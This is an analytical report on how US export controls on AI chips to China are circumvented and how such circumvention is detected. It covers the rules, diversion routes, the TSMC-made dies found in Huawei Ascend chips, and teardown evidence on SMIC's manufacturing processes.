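# Detecting Circumvention of AI Chip Export Controls from Supplier and Market Indicators

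## What the controls forbid and what counts as getting round them

The United States restricts the sale to China of advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence models. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design the best-known ones, and TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others), makes them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on civilian goods with military uses, issued the first general rule in October 2022. Chinese companies have continued to obtain large amounts of restricted computing power since then. Nobody publishes a count, so researchers, journalists and officials have to infer the flow from company accounts, customs statistics, the components inside Chinese products, the size of customers' data centres, resale listings and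 government tenders.

In this report, circumvention means obtaining controlled computing power by a route the controls were meant to close, whether or not that route is illegal. The definition is broad because the law has been patchy. A Chinese laboratory benefits about as much from renting a server in Malaysia as from using a smuggled one, but for most of this period only the smuggling was illegal. The list of chips that needed a licence also changed almost every year.

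### The rules from 2022 to mid-2026

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restates the official reasoning that such chips would help China modernise its armed forces, improve the calculations behind weapons design and testing, and carry out mass surveillance. Beijing denies that it uses commercially obtained technology for military purposes.

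The October 2022 rule restricted chips that matched or exceeded Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model, in both computing performance and the speed of the connection to other chips. The newer H100 exceeded both thresholds. Nvidia responded by slowing the connection from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and selling the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Those sales were legal, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model. BIS also extended its controls to chips made abroad. Under its foreign direct product rules, it claims authority over certain goods that foreign factories produce with American technology, software or tools, so a chip shipped from a factory in Taiwan can need an American licence.

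In October 2023 BIS closed the A800 gap by judging chips on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Chips usually run about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so TPP stays similar whichever number format a designer quotes.

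Nvidia also stayed under the new limit with the H20, an H100 with fewer working cores. The H20 kept high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor and feeds it data, which made it good at running finished models. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, the H100 is 3.3 to 6.69 times as fast as the H20, depending on the data format. Analysts usually express a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Depending on the format, 1,000 H20s come to about 150 to 300 H100e, so two estimates of China's computing power can differ by a factor of two even if they count the same chips.

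BIS added HBM itself to the controls in December 2024. A month later, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up licensing for most of the world and limited Chinese use of data centres in other countries. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

Nvidia could export the H20 to China without a licence until April 2025, when the US government told the company that it would need one. Nvidia reported in a securities filing, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025), that the government had cited the risk that the chip "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China". The government imposed the same requirement on AMD's MI308. The administration reversed course in July, and in August BIS approved sales of both chips in exchange for the US government receiving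 15% of the proceeds. Chinese officials then raised security concerns about the H20.

A larger change followed on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and that the government would collect 25%. The H200 combines the H100's processor with more memory, so each counts as one H100e by TPP. The administration, led on this issue by White House adviser David Sacks, argued that American chips would discourage Chinese rivals such as Huawei from redoubling their efforts. Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025), called this "a delusion", arguing that China would build its own industry whatever the US sold it. James Mulvenon, a specialist on the Chinese military, also thought China did not intend to depend on Nvidia, but concluded that the decision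 would matter less than its critics feared.

The terms are in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, officials now review each application on its merits instead of presuming denial. The exporter must certify that shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen remote users of the chips.

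In late February 2026 a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, said there had been "very few" licensed shipments, according to the South China Morning Post. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later released the licence records, which Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* summarises. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved 879,000 H200s and AMD MI325Xs, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, accounted for 272,000 of those approved. Nvidia replied that the approvals carried strict conditions and that it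 has since stopped shipping H200s to China. AMD said that it complies with US export law. At most 879,000 chips could therefore have been shipped under those licences, and the actual number was probably far lower.

### Where the seller loses sight of a chip

Outside China, Nvidia's chips reach their users through several channels. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, while others buy complete AI servers, which typically hold eight chips each, from builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a longer channel, in which the server first goes to one of a few big distributors, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. These distributors rarely deal with end customers, so they pass the server to one of the many smaller resellers around the world. The reseller sells it to a company that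 installs it in a data centre, often one owned by someone else.

Each firm in that chain knows its own customer. Nvidia knows the server builder and the builder knows the distributor, but both may have no record of who buys from the reseller. Even when a firm sells directly to the buyer, it can lose track of a server after delivery, because the owner can unplug it and send it elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the government's licence applications and export filings record cumulative shipments, not what is in a given building today. The filings are also not public.

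*AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) describes two methods a smuggler might use. The first is to set up many shell companies in several countries and have each place small orders with distributors. The second is to found a real cloud company as a front, order in bulk from Nvidia or a server builder, and send most of the chips to China. The second method faces stricter vetting but is cheaper per chip. Grunewald and Aird guessed that smuggling costs would reduce the chips' value for money by about 20% with the first method and 3% with the second, though both figures are very uncertain. If these estimates are even roughly right, large buyers with plausible businesses deserve more suspicion than obscure small ones.

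### What a seller has to know

Under American law, Nvidia or a server builder is liable if it had "knowledge" that the buyer meant to divert the chips, but it is not responsible for everything that happens after a resale. The controls also bind foreign resellers, on the principle that "the law follows the goods", but US officials may have no practical way to inspect a foreign company's books without help from the government concerned.

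BIS defines "knowledge" to include both positive knowledge and "awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will come about. Officials may infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. The definition sets no numerical threshold for "high".

BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* turns this into instructions. The exporter first looks for red flags, which are warning signs in a sale. Examples are a customer with little business background, a buyer who declines routine installation, and a freight company named as the final destination. If there are no red flags, the exporter may generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to verify it. If there are any, it must ask about the end use, end user and destination before going ahead, and weigh the answers. The sale may proceed if the answers explain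 the red flags. Otherwise, the exporter should refrain or submit the matter to BIS. If it sells anyway, it risks being found to have had "knowledge" of a violation.

BIS forbids "self-blinding", in which a company tries to defeat such a scheme by keeping red flags from reaching the office. Its example is a company that instructs its sales force to tell potential customers not to discuss where the goods are going. Such a policy does not protect the company from liability, and officials would usually treat it as an aggravating factor.

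*Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which BIS published in May 2025, added advice specific to AI chips. The law firm Reed Smith lists sudden jumps in orders, residential addresses and inadequate data centre infrastructure among the new red flags. Another firm, A&O Shearman, notes that the guidance recommends getting a written statement from the data centre that it can run the servers in question, and a visit by the seller or an independent auditor. These are recommendations, and they affect the seller's next sale more than chips already delivered. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the knowledge standard limits companies' liability for the end use of their exports. A large diversion can take place without any company near the top of the supply chain breaking the law.

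### Four routes

Diversion is the form of circumvention most people think of. Someone takes a controlled chip that was lawfully sold for one buyer or place and passes it to a forbidden one. The chip appears in someone's sales records but is no longer where it should be, so an investigator can in principle compare the records with where the chip actually is.

A company can also have its own design made abroad under another company's name. It obtains the die, the unpackaged piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, from a foundry that believes, or says it believes, that it is working for an acceptable customer. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reports a letter in which John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, alleges that Huawei used shell companies to get a chip this way from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers.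 The letter is an accusation, not a court's finding. Evidence of this kind of circumvention is in the foundry's order records and the finished chip, not in Nvidia's books. One BIS red flag for foundries is a Chinese-headquartered customer whose product will combine more than 50 billion transistors with HBM.

Buyers can legally stockpile chips before a ban takes effect. BIS takes months to write a rule, and the Congressional Research Service observes that the process may warn buyers of what is coming. China's competition authority had also required Nvidia, as a condition of a 2020 merger review, to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors. Three weeks before BIS published the October 2023 rule, Grunewald and Aird noted that Chinese technology companies had recently placed orders worth $5 billion for the versions Nvidia made for China. It is unclear from the total how much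 was a rush to beat the ban and how much was ordinary demand. Chips delivered in time are still in China, which makes later counts of chips there harder to interpret.

Remote access means renting computing power on chips that stay in another country. It was largely lawful until BIS restricted it in November 2026, although BIS had warned in a May 2025 policy statement that training AI models for companies headquartered in China could trigger a licence requirement. Chinese technology companies rent on a large scale, leasing about 65% of the data centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*.

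Real cases do not always fit one heading. Suppose that in 2025 the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese internet company buys 1,000 Nvidia servers, installs them in Johor and trains models there for its parent. The seller knows who owns the subsidiary. This is not smuggling, because the chips stay in Johor, or renting, because the subsidiary owns them. Some in the trade seem to have thought such sales were allowed. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that a sale to a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent needs a licence even when the buyer is outside China. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) describes this as a clarification of existing rules. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, complained that companies which had bought without a licence could keep running their chips until further notice, and it found no new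 enforcement mechanism in the guidance (FDD, 2026).

The classification depends on who owns the servers and what the seller was told. If an independent Malaysian company owns the servers and the Chinese company rents them, the case is remote access, which was probably lawful before November 2026. If the Chinese company hides behind a Malaysian nominee and the seller believes the nominee, the case is diversion even though the servers have not moved, because the seller sold them for one buyer and another has them. The import record, the building and the electricity bill could be identical in all three versions, with only the ownership papers and contracts differing. Oddly, under the January 2026 rule the parent could apply for H200s in Beijing with some hope of success, while officials would still presume denial for its subsidiary in Johor.

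### How much one sign is worth

Outsiders seldom see the contracts, so they rely on indicators, which are observable facts that are more likely if circumvention is happening than if it is not. An indicator's strength is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the fact if the buyer is diverting chips divided by the probability of seeing it if the buyer is honest. A fact with a ratio of 1 doesn't help distinguish diverting buyers from honest ones, even if it looks suspicious.

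If 5% of 1,000 large buyers divert chips, there are 50 diverters and 950 honest buyers. A warning sign, such as a data centre that looks too small for the order, might appear for 80% of diverters and 20% of honest buyers, a ratio of 4. It would then flag 40 diverters and 190 honest buyers, whose buildings may simply be unfinished. The probability that a flagged buyer is a diverter would be 40 in 230, or about 17%. That is more than triple the original 5%, but about five in six flagged buyers would still be honest.

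Now add a second sign of the same strength that is independent of the first, meaning that among diverters, and likewise among honest buyers, having one sign makes the other no more likely. Of the 40 diverters 32 show it, and of the 190 honest buyers 38 do. The probability is now 32 in 70, or about 46%. The arithmetic is quicker in odds. The starting odds are 1 to 19, and each independent sign multiplies them by its ratio:

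(1/19) × 4 × 4 = 16/19, which is a probability of 16/35, or 46%.

All three inputs are invented for illustration, and the starting rate is usually the hardest to know. If only 1% of large buyers divert chips, the same two signs raise the probability of diversion to 14%.

The ratio also depends on what the law allowed at the time. An H800 in a Chinese data centre in 2024 proves very little, because Nvidia sold that chip to China legally until the October 2023 rule. An H200 there in mid-2025 was much stronger evidence, because BIS had not yet allowed licensed sales. Once licensed deliveries began in 2026, an H200 in China could have arrived legally, so the ratio fell, but it cannot have fallen far because there were so few deliveries.

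The most common mistake in such reasoning is to treat reports as independent when they are not. If a second newspaper repeats the first one's report, its article would have appeared whether or not the buyer was diverting chips, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 17%. Suppose instead that the second newspaper is equally likely to have copied the first or to have made its own inquiries, with the same 80% and 20% rates as before. Once the first report has appeared, the second then appears for 90% of diverters and 60% of honest buyers. That is a ratio of 1.5, which raises the probability only to 24%.

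The figure of 879,000 approved chips is a harmless example. Outlook India and Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* both take it from the same committee's release, the second by way of Reuters, so a reader who has seen both articles has one piece of evidence. Signs can also overlap without any copying. A cloud company founded last year will have a short business history and steeply rising orders whether it is a smuggler's front or an honest start-up, so once an investigator has counted the short history as a warning sign, the rise in orders adds much less evidence.

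## TSMC-made dies inside Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's Ascend series is the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. Press accounts at first said that SMIC, China's largest foundry, made the Ascend 910B. Then a Canadian research firm took one apart and found that TSMC had made the die. This is probably the largest known case of a restricted company getting its own design made abroad under another company's name. No court has ruled on any part of it, and the alleged front company denies the connection.

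### From the 2020 cut-off to the first teardown

TSMC made the main computing die of the original Ascend 910, which Huawei launched in 2019. Huawei is on the Entity List, the US list of organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. Under the foreign direct product rules, those goods include chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

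Huawei then redesigned the die for SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process (the figure names a manufacturing generation, not a length on the chip) and called the new product the 910B. A news article reposted on the site Ahanova compared photographs of the two dies. The 910B had fewer processor cores than the 910, which had 32, and the article described the newer die as allegedly made by SMIC. The photographs were good evidence that Huawei had drawn a new design, but they could not show which factory made it.

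In October 2024 the Ottawa firm TechInsights found a TSMC die in a Huawei Ascend 910B. Reuters later reported, partly from two people familiar with the matter, that the die matched a chip TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and that TSMC had suspended shipments to Sophgo. It also reported that the Commerce Department ordered TSMC in November to stop shipping AI-capable chips of the 7-nanometre generation or better to China, and put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. In October 2024 Sophgo had denied any business relationship with Huawei, and Reuters could not reach it for comment in April 2025.

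### How a teardown identifies the maker

In a teardown, analysts take a product apart and examine its chips to find out who made them and how. They first open the package and separate the dies, since one package can hold parts from several companies. The original Ascend 910, for example, held a computing die, an input/output die, four stacks of HBM and two blank dies.

Next they strip a die layer by layer, photograph it and compare its layout with those of dies whose origin they know. Each foundry has its own rules about how closely designers may place transistors and wires, so a chip made at both TSMC and SMIC needs a different layout for each. If the layout is identical to that of a known TSMC die, TSMC almost certainly made the die.

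The analysts also measure the die's critical dimensions, which are the sizes and spacings of its smallest features. Every manufacturing process has a characteristic combination of these, so the analysts can identify the foundry even if the design is new. The last source of evidence is the markings on the package, usually a part number, a date code and a country. Markings are the weakest evidence of the maker because anyone can print false ones, but a date code can help show whether a sale was legal.

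The Kirin 9006C, a Huawei laptop processor, had prompted rumours of a 5-nanometre process at SMIC. TechInsights concluded that its die was identical to that of the Kirin 9000, a 2020 processor, and that its dimensions matched TSMC's 5-nanometre process, according to an article on the technology site 3DTested. The marking included "2035-CN", which by the usual convention means the 35th week of 2020 and packaging in China. That week ended on 30 August, about two weeks before TSMC says it stopped supplying Huawei. The processor was apparently old stock, so it was not evidence that SMIC had a 5-nanometre process or that anyone had violated export controls.

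Old stock could also have explained the TSMC-made die in the 910B, until the die turned out to match one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo. A teardown alone could not have shown this. It identifies the factory with near certainty, but not the customer, whose name is in the foundry's order records, or the number of dies made.

A small sample may also be unrepresentative. Suppose analysts buy five chips at random and all five contain TSMC dies. This would still happen about 5% of the time if SMIC had made the dies in 45% of the chips on the market (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). With ten chips, all containing TSMC dies, the SMIC share that gives the same 5% chance falls to 26%. Real samples are also not random, because analysts buy what dealers will sell them, and those chips may all come from one early batch.

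### The 910C and a misread launch

Most analysts say Huawei's next model, the 910C, combines two 910B-type dies in one package. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The report cites government officials who told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies for Huawei's shell companies and that Huawei now had all of them.

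Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* accepted that Huawei had deceived TSMC but thought CSIS had confused the products. It said that the dies TSMC made in 2023 and 2024 were for the original 910 and that SMIC made both newer models. It also said that the 910C had a single computing die and had "nothing to do with TSMC". Tom's Hardware seems to have reasoned that since Huawei had designed the new chips for SMIC, SMIC must have made the ones on sale.

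TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had obtained a 910C and completed its first analyses, without naming a maker. In October it reported finding TSMC dies in multiple samples, along with HBM2E, an older generation of HBM, from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). A longer extract of the Bloomberg article adds that the Samsung and SK Hynix memory came from two different samples, so Huawei had used memory from at least two suppliers in the same product. Both companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 restrictions, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Their statements are compatible with the finding if Huawei got the memory from other buyers.

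It was a mistake to treat the 910C's launch as strong evidence of who was making its dies. Huawei was about equally likely to launch the chip whether SMIC could make the dies in quantity or Huawei had a large stockpile of them from TSMC, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

### How many dies, and how many chips

The CSIS figure of more than 2 million is the lowest estimate in circulation. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they had likely ended up with Huawei. Eight days later, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) of SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, put the number at 2.9 million in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. They wrote that Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo, and that every 910B and 910C acquired by the US government,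 TechInsights and others had TSMC dies. They did not say how many samples that was.

Not all of the published estimates are independent. WorldECR (2025), a trade journal on export controls, repeats the CSIS number. A letter from Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), refers to millions of dies and $500 million of wafers, but its footnotes for both lead to SemiAnalysis. Heim's figure and SemiAnalysis's are so close that they may also share a source.

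The figure of 2.9 million dies can be roughly checked against the $500 million in wafer spending. CSIS measured the 910B die at 665.61 square millimetres, which allows about 80 dies on a standard wafer, according to a passage quoted on the industry forum SemiWiki. If every die worked, TSMC would have needed about 36,000 wafers, at roughly $13,800 each. If 70% worked, it would have needed about 52,000 wafers, at $9,700 each. Neither price seems absurd for this technology, but TSMC does not publish its prices, and the agreement is weaker evidence because both numbers come from the same analysts. The speaker who gives a figure of over $500 million in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* calls it alleged and says he has not been able to validate it personally.

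Even an uncertain count puts a limit on what Huawei could build. A 910C needs two dies, and industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, the step that joins the dies and memory into one unit. That gives:

2.9 million ÷ 2 × 0.75 ≈ 1.09 million working 910Cs.

The CSIS figure of 2 million dies gives 750,000 working 910Cs. The survival rate dates from early 2025 and may have improved since, but even with no losses Huawei could make at most 1.45 million 910Cs from 2.9 million dies. The real number must be lower, because Huawei also used dies in the 910B, which needs only one. Patel and colleagues estimated that the stock was enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which would use all 2.9 million dies and allow for no packaging losses. If a quarter of the 910Cs failed, about 790,000 would be left.

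Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910C chips and performs 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to Patel and colleagues. That is about 780 trillion per chip, or 79% of an H100. At that rate, 1.09 million 910Cs would equal about 860,000 H100e. DeepSeek reportedly found that the chip delivers 60% of an H100's performance, which would lower the total to about 650,000 H100e. Either total is close to the combined performance of the 879,000 American chips that the Commerce Department had approved for China by May 2026, and Huawei obtained the dies without a licence.

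Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. If the 2024 chips were nearly all 910Bs, the two years' chips contain about 2 million dies. If a quarter of all packages failed, Huawei would have needed about 2.6 million. The TSMC stockpile could therefore have covered almost everything Huawei shipped. Patel and colleagues believe that SMIC supplied some of the dies, but the shipments do not prove it. In September 2025 they expected the stockpile to run out within nine months.

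### The memory stockpile

Huawei also needed HBM for every chip. Patel and colleagues estimate that China bought 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at about eight stacks each. Assembling 1.45 million packages would take about 11.6 million stacks, including those lost in failed packages. If Huawei had all 13 million stacks, it had enough for every TSMC die, and memory would have limited production only once SMIC added many more dies.

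It is unclear whether Huawei had all 13 million memory stacks. SemiAnalysis described them as Huawei's stockpile in April 2025 but as China's purchases in September, and other Chinese chip designers want the same memory. If Huawei held only 8 million stacks, for example, it could have assembled 1 million packages and shipped about 750,000 working chips.

Most of this memory entered China before the controls took effect. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that Washington planned to restrict HBM, BIS announced the rule on 2 December, and companies had to comply fully by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks directly, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. CSIS treated buying in this period as legal stockpiling.

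SemiAnalysis also alleges that some HBM continued to reach China inside finished chips. BIS had restricted HBM sold separately, but companies could still export a chip containing it if the chip was slow enough. According to SemiAnalysis, Samsung's distributor, CoAsia Electronics, supplied HBM to the chip design company Faraday, which had it packaged beside a cheap, simple die. Chinese buyers could then unsolder the memory, and SemiAnalysis suspects that the companies used weak solder to make this easy. It acknowledges that the shipments were technically allowed.

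Part of the evidence was the revenue of CoAsia, a distributor, which rose steeply in 2025 just after the controls began. By September it had reportedly returned to normal, which was taken to mean that the trade had stopped. The timing makes revenue a useful indicator, but it cannot show what the customers did with the chips, and a distributor's sales can jump for ordinary reasons.

### The investigation of TSMC

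The Commerce Department has been investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo. In April 2025 two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The fine can be up to twice the value of the transactions, so a maximum of $1 billion would correspond to $500 million of sales, the same as SemiAnalysis's wafer estimate.

TSMC said that it was cooperating with the department and was committed to complying with the law. Its statement that it has not supplied Huawei since 2020 could be true of its direct sales even if Sophgo passed the dies on. But TSMC also needed a licence to make certain advanced chips for any customer in China. Heim argued that TSMC should not have made this chip for a company headquartered in China, because the design was evidently for AI and the risk of diversion was high. If he is right, TSMC could be at fault even if it did not know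 that Huawei was involved.

BIS has probably not imposed the possible penalty, although several accounts have since presented it as an actual one. SemiAnalysis wrote in the same month that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion", and SamMobile (2025) reported in October that the fine had already happened. Commerce normally starts such a case with a proposed charging letter, which gives the company 30 days to respond, and Reuters reported that the department had taken no public action. Moolenaar still called the penalty "potential" in August 2026, and no announcement appears to have followed by early December.

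Past settlements give little guidance on how large a penalty TSMC might face. Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 over more than $1.1 billion of hard drives shipped to Huawei, or about 27% of their value. Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay $252.5 million over shipments worth about $126 million, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. That is about twice the shipments' value, the maximum penalty. Applied to $500 million of wafers, these ratios give penalties of about $136 million and $1 billion.

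### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS changed the rules for foundries in January 2025, three months after the 910B teardown. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) said the existing red flag, for products with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, was too weak because a chip with fewer transistors can still exceed the performance limits. A customer can also order a modest die from the foundry and have a separate packaging company build it into something much more powerful. The foundry may not find out, because its contract can forbid it to examine the design file, and a chip's performance can be hard to work out even from the file.

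BIS therefore based the new rule on facts that the companies can check themselves. When a foundry or packaging company exports an advanced logic chip of the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, BIS presumes that it is a restricted data centre chip that needs a licence anywhere in the world. The exporter can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- The designer is "approved" or "authorized". BIS initially approved 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. An authorized designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, and no parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It must also give the foundry information about itself and its chips, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter.
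- The foundry packages the chip itself and attests that the finished product has few enough transistors.
- A packaging company on a second BIS list, which includes Samsung and TSMC, gives the same attestation.

This rule would have made a repeat of the Sophgo order much harder. Sophgo is a Chinese company, so it could not have been approved or authorized. Its 7-nanometre die would have fallen under the presumption, and TSMC could not have relied on Sophgo's description of the chip. TSMC or a listed packaging company would have had to vouch for the finished product.

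The rule had a legal weakness, however. In a letter published in July, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, pointed out that the worldwide licence requirement was actually in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce since May 2025 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She argued that foundries could again export advanced chips to unvetted intermediaries in countries such as Singapore or Malaysia. Kessler, the head of BIS, had testified that supplying a Chinese front company would still be a violation, but Warren complained that he had not confirmed BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement. Moolenaar, a Republican, saw the same ambiguity but wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, foundries including TSMC had continued to follow the rule.

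The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule mainly about renting computing power. It rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and creates a separate worldwide licence requirement for restricted chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorized. It also narrows the ways to overcome the presumption. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), foundries and packaging companies can no longer use the two attestations for designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, other countries that BIS already treated as risky, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. These designers generally have to be approved or authorized.

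The change also affects companies not accused of helping Huawei. Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot qualify as authorized and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) by the law firm Holland & Knight.

A front company would now do best to pose as an independent designer in Taiwan or an allied country and hide its Chinese owner. BIS has made this harder too. Since April 2026, a designer can be authorized only if it has applied for approval, and the status lapses 180 days after the application. The foundry must also complete a questionnaire about each authorized designer, including whether the company is legitimate and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. These checks still depend on someone discovering who really owns the designer. SemiAnalysis said in September 2025 that it believed Huawei was still using shell companies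 to get networking chips and server processors from TSMC, but it did not present this as a teardown finding.

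## New Huawei chips as evidence about China's own foundries

Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C turned out to contain Taiwanese dies, but SMIC does make advanced processors for Huawei's phones. When a new Huawei product looks Chinese-made, SMIC may have improved its manufacturing, Huawei may have used foreign chips left over from before the controls, or SMIC may have obtained equipment it was not supposed to have.

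A teardown usually shows whether a chip is old foreign stock, but not how SMIC got its equipment, because a machine leaves the same marks on silicon whether its owner bought it before the controls, under a licence or through a front company. SMIC may also have made real progress using machines it should not have had.

### Phone and laptop chips since 2023

Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone surprised most observers in August 2023. According to TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025), the phone's processor, the Kirin 9000S, was the first commercial chip in which analysts found SMIC's N+2 process, the second generation of its 7-nanometre class. The chip showed progress at SMIC but was a step back for Huawei, since TSMC had made its predecessor, the Kirin 9000, on a 5-nanometre process.

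Later that year Huawei listed the Qingyun L540 laptop with a "5nm" processor, the Kirin 9006C. Tom's Hardware's *China poised to break 5nm barrier* presumed that SMIC had made the chip. Huawei's listing was accurate, but the quoted description gave only the process, not the foundry. The teardown described above traced the chip to TSMC stock from 2020, a finding that TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* reports with "high confidence". Old stock should have been the first guess, because Huawei had been among the first customers for TSMC's 5-nanometre process, while products using SMIC's N+2 process had only just gone on sale.

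The rumour returned in May 2025 with the MateBook Fold, a laptop containing the Kirin X90. This time SMIC had made the chip, but TechInsights found that it had used its N+2 process again. In December, *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (TechInsights, 2025) reported that SMIC's next process, N+3, had appeared in the Kirin 9030, the processor in the Mate 80 Pro Max phone. Commentators had suspected a SMIC 5-nanometre chip in three products. One contained old TSMC stock, one used N+2, and the third used N+3, which was still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes.

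Huawei's September 2026 chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, fits in more transistors by stacking two dies. Huawei says this gain does not depend on a finer manufacturing process (TechNode, 2026). The video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory cut one of the chips open. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, reports that one die was made on the N+3 process and the other on N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this.

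Huawei also says that this chip has no American components (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components*). Even if that is true, SMIC could still have used American machines to make it.

The memory attached to a Huawei processor can also reveal more than the processor itself. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) is SemiAnalysis's June 2026 teardown of several Mate 80 phones. The 12-gigabyte model had Samsung memory, and the 16-gigabyte models had memory from either Samsung or CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Samsung began mass-producing the type in the 12-gigabyte model in 2022, so Huawei cannot have stockpiled it before the 2020 restrictions. Somebody sold it to Huawei later, but the chips do not show who the seller was or whether the sale was licensed.

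### Seven nanometres or five

Names like "7-nanometre" are marketing labels, and SMIC has not published a roadmap that shows where N+3 fits. In June 2025, TechInsights called N+3 SMIC's 5-nanometre process, although nobody had yet found a chip made with it. After measuring the Kirin 9030, the firm described N+3 as an extension of SMIC's 7-nanometre class. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described its performance as "approaching 5nm-class". heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* compares it to improved 7-nanometre processes.

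Ahmad and Wagner call N+3 third-generation 7-nanometre technology. They compared it with TSMC's N6, a late member of TSMC's 7-nanometre family, using a cheap MediaTek phone chip as the N6 sample. The N+2 column below is calculated from the percentage changes they give.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing of the finest wires (nm) | about 40 | 32.5 | about 40 |
| Spacing of transistor gates (nm) | 63 | 57 | 57 |
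| Height of a standard cell (nm) | 252 | 228 | 240 |
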